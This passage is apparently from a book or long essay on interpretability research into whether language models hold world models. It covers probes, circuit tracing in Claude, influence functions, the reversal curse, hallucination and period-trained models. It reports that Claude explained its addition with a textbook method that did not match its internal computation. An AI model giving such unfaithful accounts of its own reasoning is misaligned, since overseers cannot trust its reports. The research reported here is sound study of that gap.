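A probe can produce a map that isn't in the network. Suppose the network's activity records only which country a place is in. The probe can learn the middle of each country from its training examples, and it will then put Waterloo in the middle of Belgium and Leipzig in the middle of Germany. The result looks like a map of Europe, but all the locations come from the probe.

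Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this problem by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest network, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures made almost no difference. They considered this only weak evidence of a real map, because the network might also record larger regions that cross borders.

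Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, took the objection further by running the same kind of probe without a network, on static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word tends to occur with. When the vectors of the words in a name were averaged, the probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Some of the clues are easy to recognise. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

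The smallest Llama 2 did much better, with 0.87 and 0.78, but mostly because it got more countries and centuries right. Someone who knew only each place's country and guessed the average position of places there would score about 0.96, higher than any version of Llama 2. The timeline is also coarser than its R² suggests. The deaths span almost 3,000 years, and the probe's median error was 95 years. An error of that size would move Napoleon's death from 1821 to 1726 or 1916.

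Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, unlike averaged word vectors, distinguish between places with the same name, and they came even closer to Llama 2. They scored 0.79 on coordinates and 0.80 on year of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.82 for Llama 2 on the same names. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, none of the probes generalised well, whether they used the network or the vectors.

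These results undermine probe accuracy as evidence for a map, but they don't show that Llama 2 has only country labels. Half of the positions predicted from its activity were within about 760 km of the truth, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Barenholtz also removed everything in the activity that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe could still partly order places within a country, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. Removing what the static word vectors also contained lowered the correlation only to 0.46.

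So Llama 2 seems to encode some finer geographical detail that averaged word vectors lack. It may have learned this from subtler associations between words, but it would still represent where places are. The weak standard also depends on whether the network uses this information, a question Barenholtz leaves to other methods.

### Turning a time neuron up and down

To look for evidence that the models use the information their probes had found, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons that resembled the probes. In the smallest Llama 2, they found one whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. For each of the three works they tried, changing this value could change the decade the model predicted.

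They also switched off four neurons one at a time and looked for the predictions that got worse. Without one of the space neurons, the network had trouble with climate classifications. Without another, it often failed to predict "Europe" in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". Switching off a time neuron mostly hurt predictions of song and album titles. This fits the idea that the neurons supply information about place and time. However, the test articles were all about places or entertainment, so the worst errors were likely to fall on those subjects anyway.

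The decade experiment is better evidence, but it is narrow. A neuron could shift the digit after "19" without the model having a timeline. If the model did have one, moving a novel from the 1950s to the 1980s inside the network should also change the model's answers about which events its author could have known about. Nobody checked this. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that these pieces belong to a fuller causal model of the world, but acknowledged that they had not shown it.

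### Time and place in newer models

Later studies have found similar signals in other systems. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) studied commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search. They took some texts from each end of a period and subtracted one group's numbers from the other's to get a direction for time. Ranking other texts along this direction put them in fairly accurate chronological order. One of their collections was the State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. Vocabulary alone may explain that result, because presidents in different decades talk about different wars and programmes.

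Llama 2 may also store dates in a more complex form than a single direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that fits a curve through the network's activity. The curve for release dates combines several features that vary with time in different ways. Like the study of commercial models, this one reads information from the network without testing whether the network uses it.

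*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to test whether a network uses its spatial representations, with objects in an imagined scene instead of cities. The researchers found a three-dimensional space in the network's activity that represented the objects' positions. They moved an object within that space and asked the network which direction it was in. Edits for simple relations such as "left of" worked better than those for "in front of", perhaps because the latter phrase is spread over several tokens.

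The evidence on real geographic distances is less clear. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) compared prompts about somewhere "near" a city with prompts about somewhere a stated number of miles from it, and copied the model's internal activity from one to the other. Copying had a strong effect at the quantity, such as "two hundred", but a weaker and more scattered one at "miles from". These preliminary results leave open whether the model ever turns a distance into a region on a map.

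Models' behaviour also suggests that they may not combine knowledge of time and place well. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) tested eight open chat models on 320,000 prompts covering 289 cities and 37 time zones. Most of the models did well on questions that needed only knowledge of time, but results were poor on those that also needed geography. Larger models did better overall, and today's models are stronger than those tested.

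Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested three newer open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They gave each model coordinates in Los Angeles or London, asked it to describe the location, and compared the answer with text from an Airbnb listing there. Before further training, the descriptions from gpt-oss and Qwen scored worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Gemma's scored only slightly better.

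Chu and colleagues suggest that the models know little about the two cities. That may be too harsh, because the score measures similarity to a listing's wording, and most Londoners would also do badly if given only a latitude and longitude.

In their tests after fine-tuning, models that received coordinates as text were the best at recalling descriptions of places they had trained on. In areas left out of training, models did better if they received each location as a list of numbers that changes smoothly from place to place. The reply to the orbit study had similarly traced some of the network's trouble to tokens that didn't show which positions were neighbours. Writing coordinates as text seems to make it easier for models to memorise places than to learn how they are arranged.

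### From Dallas to Austin

An explanation has to combine facts as well as recall them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a simple case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When they gave it "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have relied on a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

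A single neuron often does several unrelated jobs, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The team therefore used a method called circuit tracing, which works through a substitute:

1. They trained a replacement network to imitate the effects of Claude's neurons. It uses 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any one time.
2. They labelled features by reading the texts in which each was most active. For example, one feature responds to text about law and government in Texas.
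3. They ran the prompt through the replacement, copying Claude's attention patterns and adding correction terms wherever it differed from Claude.
4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then discarded the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
5. They went back to Claude itself, suppressed or activated groups of features, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

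In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate Texas features. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

For the best test, the team asked Claude the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". As with the flipped disc in Othello-GPT, the input stayed the same and the output changed to match the edited internal state. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state required a stronger intervention.

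The graph also has links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. So Claude uses the two-step route and the simple association at the same time, and both favour the right answer.

### The same route in other models

One successful prompt in one model could be a coincidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same route in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a replacement network. For the Dallas question, they picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same groups the Anthropic team had found. As in the Anthropic study, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

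Adjusting one neuron linked to naming capitals could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions, so "Austin" would become "Texas". The network had apparently identified the state but not gone on to find its capital.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used another language model to label and group the features, which made it practical to examine 100 questions in Gemma-2-2B. The intermediate step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. The labelling system found features for the intermediate place in 97 questions, and a manual check found them in two more. Suppressing these features made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even for questions Gemma had got wrong.

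These studies make the original result much more convincing, although all three models are small and the questions follow one pattern. A model can also fail because it finds the intermediate fact too late. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, reports work from Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The networks usually identified Stevie Wonder, but they failed when they did so too late to leave enough layers for finding his mother. A person would take longer, and a language model can do something similar by writing down the first answer before looking for the second.

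### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, it used two paths in parallel:

- One path works with rough sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and estimates that the sum is near 92.
- The other path looks only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

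Consecutive numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. The closest to the estimate of 92 is 95, since 85 is seven away and 105 is thirteen away. The two paths together therefore give the right answer, and the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. The estimate also takes the place of the carried digit. The tens digits alone add up to 80, which would give 85 with the 5 attached, but the estimate rules this out.

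Suppressing the rough features for either number weakened the size estimate but did not affect the path for the last digit, which suggests that the two paths are separate.

Claude also used the same features outside arithmetic questions. In one text, it had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and when the team replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to add about 39 minutes to a start time of 6 minutes past the hour. Neither text was written as an addition problem, so memory of written-out sums can't be the whole explanation.

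### An explanation from the textbook

The team then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, and it gives good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but the team did not find it inside the network. When they traced the answer again within this conversation, they found the same features for rough sizes and last digits as before.

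Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding came from the adjustments that training made to its parameters. The training text does not describe those adjustments, so Claude had no correct report of its method to imitate.

The explanation makes sense because people worked out the carrying method and wrote it down many times. The answer came from a calculation inside the network. If we had seen only the conversation, we would probably have assumed that the same process produced both. But when a model writes out the column addition before it answers, each written digit becomes part of its input and can affect the result.

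### Lookup tables or a spiral

Researchers disagree on how to describe addition in language models. In a 2025 review of circuit research, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen point to evidence that the models store numbers along a helix, the shape of a spring. The distance along the helix can represent a number's size, and the angle around it can represent something that repeats, such as the last digit. Adding last digits then works like turning a dial with ten positions. Turning it nine steps from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 15.

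Circuit tracing doesn't recover this shape. It finds many separate features, each resembling an entry in an addition table. Hanna and colleagues warn that the replacement network can "shatter" smooth structures into pieces like these, because it is trained to preserve information but not geometry. So the table of single-digit sums in Claude may be partly a product of the method. The split between rough size and last digit is more reliable, since it fits both the shape and the separate features.

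This matters for our question because a table and a dial are different kinds of knowledge. A table needs an entry for every pair of digits, while a dial handles all pairs with one operation. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. To find a general method, researchers have to compare many prompts, and they have not yet managed to automate this for sums. When Patel and colleagues applied their labelling system to arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that others had found.

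### How much circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say that even in these they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. For the remaining prompts, we can't tell whether Claude had no simple mechanism or had one that the method missed.

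Some of the gaps come from the replacement network. Its correction terms stand for whatever it failed to imitate, and nobody can interpret them. In some graphs, they account for so much that researchers can't follow the important steps. The method also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. When Claude had to name the opposite of "small", a crucial step involved a change in where it directed its attention, which the graph could not show.

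The interventions are more reliable, but they also need careful interpretation, because the way the team makes an edit guarantees that some of its effects on other features will match the graph. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in Claude's answers, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

### Weak and strong evidence

Llama 2's map satisfies the information condition, at least coarsely. There is less evidence that the network uses the map. Switching off a space neuron made some predictions worse, but nobody changed a city's position in the map and checked whether the text changed to match. The time neuron comes closer to meeting the weak standard for dates, but only for the decades of three works.

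The Dallas result meets the weak standard more clearly. The model has an internal representation of Texas, its answer depends on that representation, and the answer changes correctly when a representation of another state replaces it. To test the strong standard, the team could have left the California features active and asked more questions about Dallas. If the model had a consistent internal account, its answers about the governor and the nearest ocean would also change, but its answer about the name of the city's football team would not. Experiments that check only the capital can't distinguish such an account from a well-organised set of separate facts.

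Addition comes closest to the strong standard, though only in a very small domain. The same features work on different numbers and in very different texts, and Claude can use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, it computed 9 internally and then reached 27. But the evidence comes from a few traced examples and doesn't show that the method stays reliable however long the numbers are.

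Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude planned ahead when writing rhyming couplets. Before it wrote the second line, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were already active. In 25 other poems, the team activated a different word at that point, and Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. Claude was planning its own sentence, however, and the strong standard requires the same ability applied to the subject, which none of these studies tested.

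## Tracing answers back to the training text

Circuit tracing can show how a network computes an answer, but not which training texts it learned this from. Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards which texts explain a whole ability. Millière and Buckner give the example of plausible chess moves, which are less mysterious when a model's corpus contains thousands of game records. Finding out what the corpus contributed to a particular answer is harder. It may have contained the answer itself, a similar problem with different numbers, or only separate facts that the network had to combine.

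### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, train the network again and see how the probability of the answer changes. For a large language model, that would mean a new training run for every document. An influence function estimates the effect from the network that already exists:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(text) is the gradient of the loss on a text, which lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter increases. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. The result estimates how much the log-probability of the answer would rise if the document carried more weight in training.

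Suppose a network has one parameter, and raising that parameter lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2 and the answer's loss at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 6, the influence by the formula is (−3) × (−2) / 6 = 1. One unit of extra weight on the document would then raise the answer's log-probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely. If the rest of the corpus constrained the parameter more strongly, with a curvature of 60, the influence would be 0.1.

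The Hessian of a real network is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that in larger models, the influential texts had a more abstract connection to the output.

### Worked procedures carry over

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents from the training text, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was about the tallest mountain and its height. The reasoning questions involved simple equations, slopes of lines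 or two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the models wrote out their steps.

The team then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, whose factual questions were more obscure, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps in documents in the sample that ranked outside the top 500.

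The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For example, the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) is the change in height divided by the change in horizontal position, or (8 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 3. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to have a similar influence on answers to slope questions with other numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning.

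For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the method in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and another was an exam question with the slope formula as the correct answer. So although the models probably hadn't copied their solutions, people had written down the method in the training text.

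Ruis and colleagues could search only a small part of the corpus, so they may have missed influential documents that contain the exact answers. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out post-training data, and the results cover only three kinds of school mathematics.

### How reliable the rankings are

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but training a large network usually stops before that. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings tested. Ruis and colleagues had some evidence in its favour. When they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

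In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by training small language models with and without the sentences that should teach a given fact or grammatical pattern. On average, influence functions gave higher scores to those sentences. But for facts in Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence named both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and another 66% named only one.

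The retraining also showed that a model may not need to see a fact stated to answer a question about it correctly. The original Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the tested facts. A new model, trained without the sentences the filter found that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, still got about 400 of those 660 right. Each question came with a fixed list of possible answers, so the new model may have relied on related facts or on which answers are common.

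The percentages from Ruis and colleagues are therefore rough. The contrast between facts and reasoning is probably more reliable, because they used the same method for both.

### Searching for the exact words

A simpler approach is to search the corpus for the words of the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data are public. For the largest of these models, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data:

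1. Before any search, an index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary.
2. For each starting point in the answer, the tool finds where the rest of the answer would go in this sorted list. The entries next to that place share the longest run of tokens with it.
3. The tool discards runs that sit inside longer ones and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words.
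4. It shows up to ten documents for each run, with the most relevant first.

Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words on web pages in the corpus. In another, OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The whole line of working, ending in 210, was in its post-training data, so even a correct calculation may contain a copied step.

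Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. A missing match doesn't rule out copying either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests in which changing the names in a piece of code left only short matches shared by many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that word search finds the source better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

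The location of a match can also mislead. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on OLMo's answers to moral questions and found little exact copying. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it has less room for copied text, and the low percentage doesn't by itself show that the model reached its decision independently of the training text.

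*DebugLM* (2026) trains a language model to tag its answers with their sources. Developers have to add these tags during training, so the method can't trace answers from a model trained without them.

### Facts stated in one direction

"Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" state the same fact, but a network trained on one of these sentences may not learn the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

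The training objective helps explain this. A sentence that ends in "Uriah Hawthorne" trains the network to predict the name from the title, but not the title from the name. Even the toy's two-word table has this gap, because it can be used to predict 1815 from Waterloo but not Waterloo from 1815. Grosse and colleagues found the same effect with influence functions. A text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

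Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it in training.

Not every sentence should be reversible. "Napoleon was a general" doesn't mean that every general was Napoleon, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the two halves of a sentence isn't always a fair test.

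The gap is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

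Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name, so a model that has learned only that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer could try each option in the forward direction to find the one that leads to her. Reasoning before answering could work similarly, with the model generating its own candidates.

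Part of the improvement may also come from corpora that state common facts in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because rare facts are less likely to appear in both orders. They propose training on every text a second time in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

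Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what happens inside a network when such a remedy works. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on reversed facts was still close to zero. When they hid words throughout the sentence and trained the networks to fill them in, accuracy on invented celebrities rose to 86.4% for one kind of network and 45% for another. It fell to zero if the training never hid the first name.

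The successful networks seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. Their internal activity for the two was not especially similar, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. A network can therefore answer consistently about who composed what without having a single record of the relationship.

### Errors that writers share

The training text can also pass on mistakes. Many writers have described Napoleon as unusually short, although he was of about average height. A network that learns to predict their writing will learn to repeat the mistake. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, calls such errors imitative falsehoods and predicts that making models larger will probably not be enough to remove them.

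Whether a network favours correct solutions seems to depend on the pattern of errors in its training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small networks on texts that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from the frequencies in the text. When the errors followed a rule that the network could learn, this difference disappeared. In larger networks, the correct solution's share fell from 5 points above the level expected from frequency to 7 points below it.

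People who get a problem right all give the same answer, while random mistakes vary. But a shared misconception recurs as consistently as the correct answer, so next-token training doesn't push a model to correct it. Post-training can help when the people who write and rate the responses recognize the misconception, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions.

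### Facts that appear only once

A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a network can learn it only from a text that states it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

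Their argument, which builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), predicts how often a base model should make such mistakes even if everything in its corpus is true. Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else:

1. If we remove one statement at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday.
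2. So if we ask about people as often as such texts mention them, about one question in five should concern a birthday that isn't in the corpus. This way of estimating what a sample has missed comes from Alan Turing.
3. A base model that answers these questions as its corpus would, with a definite date, has to guess. It will be right about once in 365 times.

The expected error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%. The theorem allows for small samples and imperfect models. With a probability of at least 99%,

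error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A sample of 1,000 is too small for this formula to guarantee anything. With 100 million examples, s = 0.2, E = 364 and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18%.

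The value of s is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements in the small corpus were all about 50 celebrities, 200 of the 250 people would appear only once, but the predicted error rate would still be about a fifth. The actual rate would be far higher on a quiz about obscure people and lower on one about celebrities.

The argument also depends on the model being calibrated, much as a weather forecaster is if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Next-token training encourages this, because a model that was consistently too confident or too cautious could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. There must also be many plausible wrong answers, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

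In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the number of false statements.

For reasoned text, the most important condition is that the facts are arbitrary. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast the publication date of *The Shining* with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. A model can get that comparison right without having seen it, by learning how decimals work. Models they trained on materials science and genomics data made more correct discoveries when more of the training facts appeared only once. Such data seem to make a model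 more likely to generate claims it hasn't seen, and in a field with patterns to learn, some of those claims are true.

### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues think these errors can be avoided. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. A base model rarely gives that reply because people rarely write down that they don't know someone's birthday. Post-training can train a model to abstain more often, since the model no longer has to match the corpus.

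Developers also have a reason not to teach models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, so a model scores better if it always guesses. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering. It should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

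Other errors about obscure subjects occur because the model fails to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and tested whether they could complete it. Gemini 3 Pro completed 94.5% of facts from rarely visited pages, but without reasoning first it could consistently answer separate questions about only 63.3% of those it had completed. For popular pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Abstaining would avoid these errors, but it would also give up answers that the model might have recalled by reasoning first.

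### Copied statements, procedures and rules

An answer can make sense because the model copied a statement, used a procedure it had learned, or applied a rule to new content. Copying doesn't require a model of the subject, since the word-count toy can do it. When OLMo gave the date of the Space Needle, it only had to repeat what someone else had found out.

Knowledge copied from the training text can lead a model to give a sensible answer even when it should follow the prompt instead. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models had to turn lists of facts into prose without changing the facts. One list gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, and Llama 4 Scout changed it to 1620, the correct year.

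A procedure requires more, because a model finding a new slope has to keep track of the numbers in the problem and use each in the right place. Claude's internal features for adding two numbers meet the weak standard for those numbers. But the slope formula works the same way for a hillside and a graph of prices, so a model can use it correctly without representing either. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that early training on abstract procedures helped language models learn later from ordinary text, code and mathematics, which is further evidence that models can learn procedures separately from subjects. Some of the order in an argument may also come from a learned habit of putting reasons before conclusions, as the entailment studies suggested.

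Llama 4 Scout seemed to apply a rule when the list gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl. It rejected the date on the grounds that Kryl had not yet been born. If that was its real reason, the model must have represented the singer's birth, the album's release and the order in which they have to happen, which counts as a small model of the subject by the weak standard.

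The model's stated reason doesn't establish that it compared the dates, because Claude also gave a good explanation of addition that didn't match the method it had used. The model may have learned only that "album" seldom appears near "1848". A better test would use an invented singer, give the year of birth in the prompt and move it from before the album's release to after it. If the model's verdict changed each time, it would be using the relation between the two dates. For real people and events, researchers can rarely rule out copying unless they control the training text, as they do when they train a model only on old books.

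The strong standard would require the model to follow the consequences further. Even if Kryl had been born in 1820, the album would still be impossible, because nobody could make or sell a music recording in 1848.

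## Modern physics put to a model trained on text from before 1900

If a language model has never seen any text written after a certain date, it cannot have copied an idea that nobody had before then. Researchers therefore train period models, which are language models whose training text stops at a chosen date. Asked what a computer is, a model that stops at 1913 should describe a person who does calculations, as Wilkowski (2026) points out in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*

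In the best-known proposal for using this method, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the interview, reported in Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he called this a good test of artificial general intelligence and said he thought the AI systems available at the time of the interview would clearly fail it.

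### What the corpus would contain in 1911

General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The training text of a model with a 1911 cutoff would already include some of the ideas that led to it. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and had since noticed that someone in a closed lift can't tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Light that crosses an accelerating lift appears to bend towards the floor, so gravity should bend light too.

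The effect is tiny in a lift. Light takes about 10⁻⁸ seconds to cross three metres, and in that time a lift accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared gains ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton. The Sun's gravity is strong enough for astronomers to measure the bending. Einstein's 1911 argument gives the angle for light that grazes the Sun as

α = 2GM / (c²R)

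where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This comes to about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The finished theory of 1915 doubles it to 1.75. A model could find the method for the smaller figure in its corpus, but the larger one would require work that nobody had published by 1911.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't take this kind of step. Zahavy distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation, from deduction, which applies known rules, and induction, which draws rules from many cases. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's premises from the theory itself. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises, but considers it structurally incapable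 of formulating them. Because this claim covers all language models, the failure of one small period model would add little support for it.

### The training of GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried a harder version of the test in 2026 with a project called Machina Mirabilis. The model, GPT-1900, was meant to know nothing after 1899, which rules out special relativity as well as almost all of quantum physics. Hla trained it in four stages:

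1. A network with 3.3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token of about 22 billion tokens of old text.
2. It continued this training on another 290 million tokens of old physics.
3. It learned to answer questions from examples written by a modern language model.
4. In reinforcement learning, it answered physics problems, a modern model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

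Hla published many versions of the model under the username mhla, with short descriptions called model cards. The card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the task used in the last stage. The model received evidence for phenomena such as the photoelectric effect or radioactive decay and had to work out why 19th-century physics couldn't explain it.

GPT-1900 was poorly suited to this test. Its base model had only about seven tokens of general text for each parameter. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested it on grade-school science questions. It got 36.7% of an easier set right and 23.9% of a harder set, where guessing among four options would score 25%. The modern wording of the questions may have lowered its scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, its score rose from 32.3% to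 36%. Even so, a model that can't reliably answer school science questions is unlikely to derive new physics.

### The photoelectric effect

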